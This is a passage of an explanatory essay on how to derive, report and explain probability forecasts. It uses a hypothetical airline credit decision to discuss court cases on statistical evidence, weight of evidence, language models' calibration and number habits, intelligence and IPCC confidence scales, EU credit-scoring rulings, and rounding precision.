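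The prosecutor in *People v. Collins* supplied the chances himself. He put a partly yellow car at 1 in 10, a man with a moustache at 1 in 4, a Black man with a beard at 1 in 10 and a woman with a ponytail at 1 in 10. An encyclopedia article on the case gives the other two as 1 in 3 for a blonde woman and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. The product is 1 in 12 million, which he invited the jury to treat as the chance that the Collinses were innocent. He added that his estimates were conservative and that the real figure was more like one in a billion, and the jury convicted them both.

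Malcolm Collins appealed, and the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968). The court warned that mathematics was "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society". It found no evidence for any of the six figures, and no proof that the six characteristics were independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches. If 10% of men have beards and nine in ten of those also have moustaches, then 9% of men have both, but multiplying 1/10 by 1/4 gives only 2.5%. Correcting that single overlap changes 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 3.3 million. The airline calculation avoids this mistake by making each chance conditional on what came before it, as in the chance that no investor steps in *if* the lender refuses.

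Even if the prosecutor's figures had been correct, they would have given the chance that a randomly chosen couple fits the description. The jury needed the chance that a couple who fit it were the robbers, which also depends on the base rate, and the prosecutor left that out. The odds form shows how much the two chances can differ. If four million couples could have been in the area and nothing else is known about the Collinses, their starting odds of guilt are about 1 to 4 million. If the robbers certainly fitted the description, the match multiplies those odds by 12 million, giving 3 to 1, or 75%.

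In an appendix, the court assumed the 1 in 12 million figure was right and calculated the chance that at least one more couple fitted the description, given that one did. It got over 40%. The formula is correct, but it gives 40% only if about 12 million couples could have been there. With four million, it gives 16%. The judges wrote that nobody could determine the number of couples, only that it exceeded several million. The opinion is famous for warning against unsupported numbers, but its own 40% was unsupported. Its conclusion still holds, because even a 16% chance of a second such couple would have been a serious obstacle to conviction.

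### Thin data: R v T

The footwear expert in the English murder case *R v T* had some data and considered how his factors depended on one another. He compared marks at the scene with a pair of Nike trainers belonging to the defendant, T. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011) describe his method in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*. The sole pattern was certain to match if T's shoes made the marks, and had a 20% chance of matching if other shoes did, because 20% of the shoes examined in the Forensic Science Service's laboratories had that pattern. The likelihood ratio for the pattern was therefore 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. About half of the relevant shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. Further ratios for size and damage brought the combined ratio to roughly 100.

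The jury never heard this. The expert looked up his total in a table that listed ratios between 10 and 100 as "moderate" support, and testified that there was a moderate degree of scientific support for the view that T's trainers made the marks. According to the blog post *If shoe fits you must not calculate it* (2012), he wrote three reports and gave evidence without mentioning the numbers. He described the calculation as a way to confirm an opinion based substantially on his experience.

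Under cross-examination he gave different figures. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole pattern over roughly a decade, while people in Britain had bought some 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. On those figures, well under 1% of sports shoes had the pattern, and its likelihood ratio would be several hundred instead of 5. So the likelihood ratio also depended on the choice of reference class. "Other shoes" could mean shoes sold in Britain or shoes taken from suspects, and the evidence against T looked far stronger if it meant shoes sold in Britain.

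The Court of Appeal allowed T's appeal in 2010. It held that an expert must set out how he reached his conclusion. It also objected to the data, because the laboratory's database held 8,122 shoes while the British public bought about 42 million pairs a year. It said experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA evidence and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. A footwear expert might often have to say only that a shoe "could have made" a mark. The case summary *T, Regina v* adds that experts who went further should call their view subjective and avoid the word "scientific".

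The judgment dismayed many forensic scientists. In *Evidence evaluation* (2011), Berger and colleagues warned that parts of it could harm the future of their field. Their paper expanded on a position statement that many scientists, statisticians and lawyers had signed. In *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* (2012), Morrison argued that the court had confused a way of reasoning with the data used in it. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations. An expert can make that comparison with or without a database, though Morrison strongly prefers databases that represent the relevant population.

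Redmayne and colleagues accept that the switch between databases was a good reason to allow the appeal, and they welcome the demand for openness, but they object to the remedy. Any shoe with a matching sole could have made the mark, so the phrase "could have made" conveys almost nothing, and a jury may hear it as "probably made". A database needs to contain the right shoes, but its size compared with the whole market matters little, as election polls of about a thousand people show. People suspected of crimes may buy different trainers from everyone else, so the laboratory's collection could well have been the better comparison. Without numbers, one expert may call evidence "moderate" when another would call it "very strong".

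They also note that a second expert was able to check the first expert's work because the first had broken it into separate ratios. An expert who is given only an overall impression can dispute it, but has no specific ratio to correct.

English courts have since accepted experts' verbal assessments more readily than numerical ones. In a 2013 judgment on DNA findings, published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that an expert needs statistics to give an opinion on the value of the findings. The guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) takes the opposite approach to *R v T*. It bases evaluation in every forensic discipline on likelihood ratios, which are informed by expert knowledge as well as data.

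### What a reader needs in order to check the number

To redo the Corvane calculation, the airport would first need to know exactly what counts as failure, since an airline that suspends flights for a month and then resumes them might or might not count. The airport would also need the names of the 20 loss-making airlines, the years covered and the source of the records. Names matter more when the forecaster is a language model, because readers need them to look up the airlines and check a figure like "3 of 20".

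The model should also give the classes it decided against and the probability each would produce. For example, it could write "31%, using loss-making airlines; all regional airlines would give 15%, and the five with large loans due would give 60%." This is only a line longer than "31%", and the airport can use it to decide what to ask about.

For each piece of evidence, the airport needs both halves of the likelihood ratio. If half of failed airlines had paid late, that points towards failure only if a smaller share of surviving airlines had done so. The airport also needs to know where the two figures come from, whether they describe the same kind of airline as the base rate does, and whether the evidence overlaps with anything already counted. If the model breaks the event into parts, it should specify what each probability assumes has already happened.

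Some of these inputs will be guesses, which is acceptable if the model labels them as guesses. The airport can then put in its own figures and see how much the answer changes. If the calculation gives 31% but the model reports 25% because 31% seemed high, the derivation should include that adjustment. If the model chose the figure first and did the calculation afterwards to confirm it, the model should disclose that too.

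## Showing the evidence and how much of it there is

Someone who sees only the 18% base rate in the Corvane calculation can't tell how much new evidence would change it. By Laplace's rule, 3 failures among 20 loss-making airlines give a base rate of 18%, and so do 36 failures among 200. If the airport then found three more loss-making airlines in another country's records, and all three had stopped flying, the estimate from 20 airlines would rise to 28%, while the one from 200 would rise only to 20%.

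One head in 2 coin tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If the next eight tosses all land heads, the rule gives (9 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 83% in the first case and (28 + 1)/(48 + 2) = 58% in the second. Each new toss changes the estimate less when there are more earlier tosses.

### Keynes's weight of arguments

The economist John Maynard Keynes called this "weight" in "The Weight of Arguments", a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). The probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favorable and unfavorable evidence, while its weight depends on how much relevant knowledge there is compared with relevant ignorance. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but Keynes held that it always increases the weight. He was unsure how important the idea was, and he thought people could compare two weights only in a restricted class of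 cases. Forty tosses clearly outweigh two, but comparing 20 airline records with one thorough audit of Corvane is much harder.

Low weight is different from low probability. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts how Keynes returned to this distinction in his *General Theory*. He warned against attaching great weight to very uncertain matters, and added in a footnote that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable". In this sense, a 3% chance estimated from ten thousand companies is much less uncertain than a 50% chance estimated from two tosses, even though it is less probable.

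A forecaster needs to know the evidence weight, meaning how much evidence a probability is based on and therefore how far new evidence should move it. Usually, the more evidence there is, the less new evidence should move the probability, but this is not always so. If the airport learns that half of its 200 records came from an unreliable register, it knows more than before, but new cases should now move its estimate further. Keynes's claim that new evidence always increases the weight does not allow for this, though his comparison of knowledge with ignorance leaves some room for it, because the airport has discovered that it was more ignorant than it thought.

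A probability estimate also depends on background knowledge. Laplace's rule treats every bias as equally likely at first, but eight heads in a row from a coin in someone's own pocket should barely move their estimate from 50%, because what they know about ordinary coins is as strong as evidence from thousands of tosses. A model that bases an estimate on two observations should therefore also state its prior assumptions.

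The airport can use the weight to decide whether to look for more evidence. Suppose it would stop giving Corvane credit if the chance of failure reached 25%. If the 18% is based on 20 airlines, three more cases could change that decision, so the foreign records may be worth buying. They probably aren't worth buying if it is based on 200.

### How language models weigh 64 coin tosses

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models take the amount of evidence into account. The study used nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each model read about a coin with an unknown chance of heads. Sometimes it saw every toss in order, and sometimes only the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin, because the order of independent tosses is irrelevant.

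The researchers then added new tosses, usually sixteen, with either 25% or 75% heads, and asked for the estimate again. By repeating this with different proportions of heads in the old evidence, they could fit an equation:

new estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

Here c is a constant, a measures how much the old evidence still affects the estimate, and S measures how much the new evidence affects it. With m new tosses, the weight of the old evidence is

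w = m · a / S

This converts the old evidence into an equivalent number of new tosses. For an ideal reasoner who has seen 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. A model with a = 0.6 and S = 0.35 would have a w of about 27, which means it gives the 64 old tosses the weight of 27 new ones. If a model pulls all its estimates towards 50%, w doesn't change, because a and S shrink by the same factor.

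Li and colleagues asked for the estimate both as the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses and as the chance of heads on the next toss. An ideal reasoner would give the same answer to both. Here are the weights for five of the larger models. Each weight should be 64.

| Model | Record, next hundred | Counts, next hundred | Record, next toss | Counts, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
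| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as counts. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Among the smaller models, multiplying the stated number of tosses by eight changed the weight by a factor of only 0.7 to 3.5.

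These errors don't show in the first answer. The researchers took cases where a model's estimates after a record and after counts were within two percentage points of each other, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. Depending on the share of heads in the new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B's estimates differed by 11 points after a record but only 4 after counts. Gemma-3-27B's differed by 15 and 24 points. An ideal reasoner's would differ by about 10 points in every case. Since some models overreact to new evidence after counts and others underreact, no single correction would fix them all.

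The proposed explanation is that the models do not store the amount of evidence behind an answer and have to recover it from the text each time. In one test, the researchers prevented Llama-3.1-8B from looking back at the first 48 of 64 tosses when it answered. The record's influence on the estimate fell to 34% of its previous level, and its weight to 29%. This fits the explanation, though the researchers note the test could not rule out a separate store of weight.

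Letting a model reason in writing before it answers had a large effect. When three of the open-weight models did this for the next-toss question, 64 tosses had the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. In nearly all of their reasoning texts, the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated an answer from the total.

However, the models sometimes miscounted. When they were given a record of 64 tosses and then a new batch, 64% to 79% of their answers matched the true totals, compared with 94% to 99% when they were given a summary instead of the record. When the written and true counts implied different answers, Qwen3.8-27B's answer matched the written count in 179 of 183 cases and Qwen3-32B's in 33 of 38. In one example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. Writing the evidence down therefore led the models to give it about the right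 weight, but it also allowed counting errors to affect their answers. A reader with the original record could find these errors.

The researchers also tested three proprietary models. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 67 to 72 but gave counts a weight of only 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon, also with reasoning off, gave weights between 58 and 64, though it still reasoned on a few prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight of 66, but its reasoning cannot be switched off, so its result does not show what it would do without written reasoning. The best current systems may not make the worst errors in the table.

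Coin tosses are unusually clean evidence, and it isn't obvious how many tosses a lender's refusal to extend a loan would equal. But the experiment shows a risk for assistants that compress long conversations into notes. A note that reads "Corvane: 18%" omits the 20 airlines used in the estimate, and the assistant can't recover them in a later conversation. Even recording "3 of 20" would help only if the assistant used both numbers in its next calculation.

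### What an evidence trail contains

An evidence trail lists what a forecast rests on and what each item did to the number. An invented one for the 31% forecast about Corvane might look like this:

| Source | Date | What it contributed | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| National aviation register | March 2026, covering 2005–2025 | 3 of 20 loss-making airlines stopped flying within a year | 18% |
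| Fuel supplier's court claim | 9 October 2026 | Late payment, twice as common among airlines that fail | 31% |
| News report about the claim | 10 October 2026 | Nothing new, because it repeats the claim | 31% |
| Bank analyst's forecast of 35% | 20 October 2026 | Not used, because the analyst relied on the same claim | 31% |

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has detailed rules for the first two columns. Its directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) tells analysts to cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. For Corvane, that means the court claim, not the news report. Analysts must say who produced the source, when, and how a reader can find it. They must also describe anything that affects its quality, such as its age or a possible bias. The directive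 strongly encourages them to add an overall statement of which sources matter most and which conflict.

If a source may change or disappear, as a web page can, the agency must keep its own record of it for at least a year. A language model that searches the web needs the same precaution, since the text at a link may change before anyone checks it. A model also uses information it learned in training, and it usually cannot reliably identify where that information came from. It should label such items "from training, source unknown" in the trail and give the date at which the training data end. The airport can then see, for example, that the training data do not cover a merger last month.

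ICD 206 requires a citation wherever a judgment depends on a source, but it does not require a statement of how much the source changed the judgment. The last column of the table adds this, and it should also include the likelihood ratio, because the same late payments add a different number of points to each base rate. Listing a source does not show that it affected the number, but researchers can test this by removing the source and asking the AI again.

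The trail must also show whether the model derived a number itself or took it from someone else. If three models each put Corvane's risk at 35% because they all copied the analyst, the airport has only one opinion, though it may feel reassured by their agreement. A figure copied from a prediction market's price must also be labeled as copied.

When a model is given a probability without the evidence behind it, it has to estimate how much weight the figure deserves. Li and colleagues included prompts in which a source reported only the coin's chance of heads. Under the next-hundred question, Llama-3.1-8B did not change the reported figure after sixteen new tosses. Under the next-toss question, it gave the figure as much weight as 54 tosses. The three models that reasoned before answering gave reported figures much less weight, equal to between 3 and 9 tosses, but they used different rules.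 Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the reported figure and used only the tosses, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated how likely the source was to be right. No single rule is correct for every source, so the airport needs to know who the analyst is and how often the analyst's forecasts have been right.

### Separate scales for confidence and likelihood

Few readers will study a full trail, and climate scientists and intelligence analysts have tried to summarize the state of the evidence in a word or two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses two scales, likelihood and confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines likelihood as a probability, with "very unlikely" meaning 0–10%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the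 type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far it and the experts agree. The guidance warns against interpreting confidence as a probability.

IPCC authors must support each key finding with a "traceable account", which describes in the chapter how they evaluated the evidence and agreement. An outside review had recommended this, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*. The account can include the standards of evidence they applied, the assumptions they made, and how they reconciled conflicting lines of evidence.

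The guidance also limits when authors may give a probability. If they know only the direction of a change, they should report the direction and, where possible, their confidence in it. If they also know its rough size, they may add that. They should give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. They must not use "about as likely as not" (33–66%) to express a lack of knowledge, so a model following this rule could not answer "50%" to mean it doesn't know.

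Under these rules, a model could not give the airport its 31%, because a base rate from three failures and a likelihood ratio from four would hardly justify high confidence. It could report, perhaps with medium confidence, that Corvane is more likely to fail than a typical regional airline, and then give its traceable account. The rules sensibly protect readers from poorly supported numbers, but the airport still has to decide about the credit, and without a number from the model it will have to come up with its own.

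ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive known as ICD 203, requires US intelligence analysts to make difficult judgments even at the risk of being wrong. They express likelihood in one of seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Their confidence may be based on the logic of the assessment, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their understanding of the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

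A model following ICD 203 could write, "Corvane is unlikely to stop flying within a year (20–45%). Confidence in this judgment is low, because the base rate rests on three failures." It would have to separate its information from its assumptions and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, it would list developments that would change the forecast, such as the lender extending Corvane's loan, and it could add how much each would change it. If it had given 18% the month before, it would also have to explain the change.

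The percentages are useful because the same words mean different things under the two standards. "Very unlikely" is 0–10% for the IPCC but 5–20% in ICD 203, and "likely" is 66–100% for the IPCC but 55–80% in ICD 203.

Confidence labels have not worked as well in practice as intended. A review written in 2019 and released by the National Intelligence University (2024) found that US agencies disagreed about what determines a confidence level and that "moderate" appeared to be the default. It also found that senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared together, and that the rule about separate sentences had not ended the confusion. Climate reports have had similar problems. *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that authors applied the IPCC's scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between them remained unclear.

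The amount of evidence limits how extreme a probability can reasonably be. The university's review gives the example of analysts who have low confidence that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, and calls the combination nonsensical. Laplace's rule shows why. Without other knowledge, a forecaster needs at least 18 cases, all with the same outcome, to reach 95%, and cannot get above 80% with only three. Low confidence therefore fits a forecast near the middle of the scale much better than one near either end.

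A language model could easily add "moderate confidence" to every answer, as the agencies seem to have done. "Three failures among 20 airlines" is harder to misuse, because it has a definite meaning and the airport can check it.

### Credit scores in EU law

The IPCC and US analysts write for governments, but in the European Union individuals have some legal right to an explanation when a computer produces a probability about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing, and entitles those individuals to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

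These rules can apply to a credit agency even if it only calculates a score and leaves the decision to a lender. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the probability that someone will meet their payment commitments is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* gives two main reasons for the Court's ruling. First, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score effectively decided the outcome. Second, a different ruling would have left a gap in applicants' protection, because the agency would have had no duty to explain its logic and the bank would not have known it. The law firm Michalsons reports that the Court left a German court to decide whether an exception in national law allowed the scoring.

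The second ruling concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it had applied so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. The Court suggested telling customers how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm alone would not be enough. If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to a court or the supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

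None of this helps Corvane, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. Suppose a phone company asks a language model how likely an applicant called Marta is to miss a payment. The model answers 20%, and the company almost always refuses people who score above 15%. By the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the 20% would probably count as a decision about Marta. Publishing the model's parameters would not explain the number to her. A plausible paragraph about her missed payments would not explain it either if something else had produced it, because the Court asked for the procedure "actually applied".

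The operator could try to show how different data would have changed the result by asking the model again with the missed payments removed. If the answer fell to 8%, the operator would have something useful to tell Marta. But it would need to ask many times with the same wording, since Schoenegger and colleagues found that changing only the instructions can move a model's forecasts by several points.

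The explanation the Court described covers Marta's own data and how the company used them. An operator could give her that full explanation without revealing whether the 20% is based on twenty past customers or twenty million.

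## How many digits a probability can support

The Corvane calculation gives 30.77%, which the table rounded to 31%. Reporting all four digits would be false precision, which means giving more detail than the method can support. A sample of 20 airlines with three failures is too small to distinguish 30.77% from 30.76%. It is less obvious whether it is also too small to distinguish 31% from 30%, or from "about a third".

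If a forecaster has a long record, you can test how many digits their probabilities support by rounding the old forecasts and scoring them again. If the scores get no worse, the extra digits probably contained little information. The blogger niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, imagines a forecaster called Omar who gives every probability to five digits, such as 24.566%. But events that Omar puts at 5% happen just as often as events he puts at 15%, so most of his digits are noise.

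### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) applies this test to 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Many foreign-policy analysts consider such questions too complex for exact probabilities and prefer to express the odds in words.

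The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins and rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin. With three equal bins, which might stand for low, moderate and high confidence, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then compared each question's Brier score before and after rounding. A rise from 0.160 to 0.200, for example, counts as a 25% loss. The average losses were as follows.

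| Forecasters | Seven bins of US intelligence | Seven equal bins | Three equal bins | Two equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The very large figures for superforecasters can mislead because their error scores were already close to zero, so a small increase is a large percentage. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Moving the forecast to 7.1%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bins, raises the error to 0.005, which is nearly thirteen times as much but still tiny. The median loss for superforecasters with seven equal bins was lower, at 10.2%. The seven bins that US intelligence analysts use reduced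 accuracy less because they are narrow at the ends of the scale, where a few points matter most.

Rounding to seven equal bins slightly improved ordinary forecasters' median score on forecasts below about 14%, probably because many of those forecasts were too extreme and rounding moved them towards the middle. It made superforecasters less accurate everywhere on the scale.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins into which each person's forecasts could be rounded without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, or steps of about nine percentage points. About an hour of training in probability was associated with finer precision, but education and skill with numbers were not. The participants were volunteers who made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results may not extend to forecasts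 about the next decade.

### Whether an undetectable loss means an empty digit

Ordinary forecasters show no significant loss of accuracy when their forecasts are rounded to the nearest ten percentage points, and superforecasters show none at the nearest five. Gregory Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that forecasters shouldn't adopt such rounding as a rule, because the last digit probably does contain information, but too little for the test to detect.

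If the right probability is 42% and a forecaster rounds it to 40%, the expected Brier penalty rises by 0.02², or 0.0004. On any single forecast, luck changes the difference between the two scores by about 0.02, fifty times as much. It would take nearly ten thousand independent forecasts of this kind for the average loss to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that people who answered more questions may have appeared more precise partly because smaller losses can be detected in larger samples.

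Lewis also doubts that people think in a small set of fixed values. Someone who can't decide between 10% and 15%, but leans towards 10%, might sensibly say 12%, and rounding would discard that lean. Superforecasters often give such in-between numbers, and it would be odd if this habit made their forecasts worse.

Lewis goes too far in saying that rounding definitely shouldn't improve accuracy, because it did improve some ordinary forecasters' extreme forecasts. Still, rounding is a crude way to correct overconfidence. A forecaster whose 2% events happen 5% of the time could raise the 2% to 5% and keep the distinctions between other forecasts. Omar is a harder case for Lewis, whose argument assumes that a forecaster's small distinctions tend towards the truth. Nobody can assume that about a new language model without a track record.

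Lewis argues against rounding even when the loss is only 0.0004. On this view, if a decision depends on whether the chance of a famine is 12% or 10%, the estimate deserves more work, and if there is no time for that, the unrounded estimate is still slightly better. Rounding errors also carry through later calculations, so using 10% instead of 12% makes every product one-sixth too small.

Lewis proposes stating the best estimate precisely and adding its resilience, meaning how far it would probably move with more evidence or thought. His example is a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan, which he would expect to move by six points after another five hours' work. For Corvane, a model could write, "31%, but three more failures among loss-making airlines would raise this to 44%." This gives the airport the best estimate and some idea of how much evidence supports it. The airport can check the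 claim about resilience by seeing how much the model's forecasts move when new evidence arrives. Lewis accepts that this much detail is excessive when he is only telling a friend when he'll be back from town.

### Why small probabilities need different rounding

The cost of rounding also depends on where the number lies. If the right probability is q and a forecaster states p, the expected increase in the logarithmic penalty is

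cost = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Stating a true probability of 42% as 40% increases the expected logarithmic loss by 0.0205 − 0.0197 = 0.0008 nats, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Stating a true 0.1% as 1% increases it by 0.0090 − 0.0023 = 0.0067 nats.

| Right probability | Stated probability | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
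| 42% | 40% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

Which mistake is worse depends on the score. The logarithmic score penalizes changing 0.1% to 1% about eight times as much as changing 42% to 40%, while the Brier score penalizes it only a fifth as much.

Which score is more useful depends on the decision. A bank with a €10 million loan at stake would misjudge its expected loss by €200,000 if it used 40% instead of 42%, and by €90,000 if it used 1% instead of 0.1%. But an insurer that sets premiums in proportion to risk would charge about 5% too little in the first case and ten times the correct premium in the second.

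Bins of equal width hide large differences in odds near 0% and 100%. A bin from 95% to 100% groups 96% with 99.99999%, though the odds are 24 to 1 for the first and about ten million to 1 for the second. To avoid this, niplav proposes measuring precision in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, going from 50% to 67% is about the same size step as going from 99% to 99.5%, since both roughly double the odds. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling is one bit.

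The same essay proposes replacing rounding with random noise. In a small set of forecasts, rounding can improve the score by luck, as when an 80% forecast becomes 90% and the event happens. Adding noise to the log-odds many times and averaging the scores makes the score worsen much more smoothly as the noise increases. In tests on four sets of human forecasts, the noise had to be roughly 1.2 to 1.5 wide on the log-odds scale before the average logarithmic score worsened by 0.01.

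That threshold was arbitrary, and it is about twelve times the loss from rounding 42% to 40%. The test therefore can't show that smaller differences are meaningless, so Lewis's objection applies here too. The log-odds scale is still a better guide than equal bins for rare events, because the gap between one in a thousand and one in a hundred is large on that scale.

### The numbers language models favor

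Language models often use far fewer numbers than their scale allows. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values.

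GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of the answers it rated 95 were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated more than two-thirds of its answers 100, and 79% of those were right. It answered 78% of all the questions correctly, so a user could learn almost nothing from a rating of 100. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini. With so many right and wrong answers tied at 100, the AUROC could not have been much above 0.6, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

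A small set of values limits accuracy even if a model uses it perfectly. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) calculates the smallest possible average error for a model that uses k values to express quantities spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each value covers a stretch of 100/k points, and the average distance from the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its width, or 25/k points. The minimum error is 0.9 points with 28 values and 8.3 with three. Values bunched between 90 and 100, like those the models use most often, would give a larger error.

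Dai and Wang then tried other scales and found that 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for all six models and for a seventh, smaller one. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 0.08 to 0.05, and its ratings separated right from wrong answers slightly better. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse.

The improvement on the 0–20 scale probably came from its unfamiliarity, which partly disrupted the models' habit of writing common round numbers. Even on a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 chose multiples of five 77% of the time. The improvement can't have come from finer distinctions, because each step on the 0–20 scale is worth five percentage points. That gives the same 21 levels as the multiples of five on a 0–100 scale, which the models already preferred.

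These ratings look like default numbers, which a model tends to write regardless of the evidence. A derived number, such as the 31% for Corvane, is calculated from stated inputs. Changing the scale may help with default numbers but make derived ones less accurate. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four models problems for which Bayes' rule determines the right probability. Scales of 0–13 and 0–15 increased their average error by about 7 to 12 percentage points compared with 0–100. Jhang did not test 0–20, but converting a calculated 31% to 4.03 out of 13 has no benefit.

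In another of Jhang's experiments, asking the same four models to work through the arithmetic reduced their average error on such problems from 5.05 points to 0.76. Dai and Wang deliberately did not ask their models to reason about their confidence, so their results describe quick ratings and may not hold for a model that calculates first.

A reader can't reliably tell whether a number is a default or was calculated just by looking at it. A rating of 95% could come from a count of 19 in 20. An odd-looking 17% could be a habit, since *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions avoid round numbers when asked to pick a number, while their untuned versions do not. Changing the inputs is more informative. If the Corvane records showed six failures among the 20 loss-making airlines instead of three, the same calculation would give 48%. If the model still answered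 31%, its answer would not be coming from the stated calculation.

### How readers hear exact numbers

People tend to assume that a speaker has a reason for being exact. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) reports a study in which 90 students read that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", then marked the earliest and latest dates on which they thought it might finish. Those dates were on average 140 days apart for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". The effect disappeared when readers doubted the speaker's knowledge or honesty.

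In *The power of precise numbers* (2013), Zhang and Schwarz tested whether it matters who supplies the number. Participants saw the retail price of a DVD drive and estimated what the shop had paid for it. When a retailer gave the price as $30, their estimates averaged $8.20 below it, compared with $4.70 below when the retailer gave it as $29.75. When a computer program had supposedly calculated the price, exactness made no reliable difference.

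It is unclear whether people treat a chatbot as a retailer or as a calculator. The program in that study only averaged prices, but a chatbot converses and explains its answers, and this could lead readers to assume that it chose its digits for a reason.

Exact numbers can also make a speaker seem more confident. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer in which people judged someone who answered "2,611 miles" more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In a price-guessing game, 163 participants preferred advisers who suggested figures like $63 to those who suggested ones like $60.

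It is reasonable to infer that a person who gives a more precise estimate knows more. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision provided information about the estimates beyond the speakers' confidence ratings. The same inference is much riskier for a language model, which can produce "31.4%" as easily as "30%" without knowing any more.

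*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that signs of high confidence made people trust a chatbot's answers slightly more before they learned whether the answers were right. Trust then fell more sharply after a confident wrong answer than after a hesitant right one. The study compared high and low confidence, so it doesn't show whether people would trust a chatbot's 31% more than its 30%.

### Points, ranges and round numbers

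The airport, which would stop giving Corvane credit at a 25% risk of failure, could receive the same forecast in several forms.

| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Exact point | 30.8% |
| Rounded point | About 30% |
| Range | 20–45% |
| Point with resilience | 31%, rising to 44% if three more loss-making airlines turn out to have failed |

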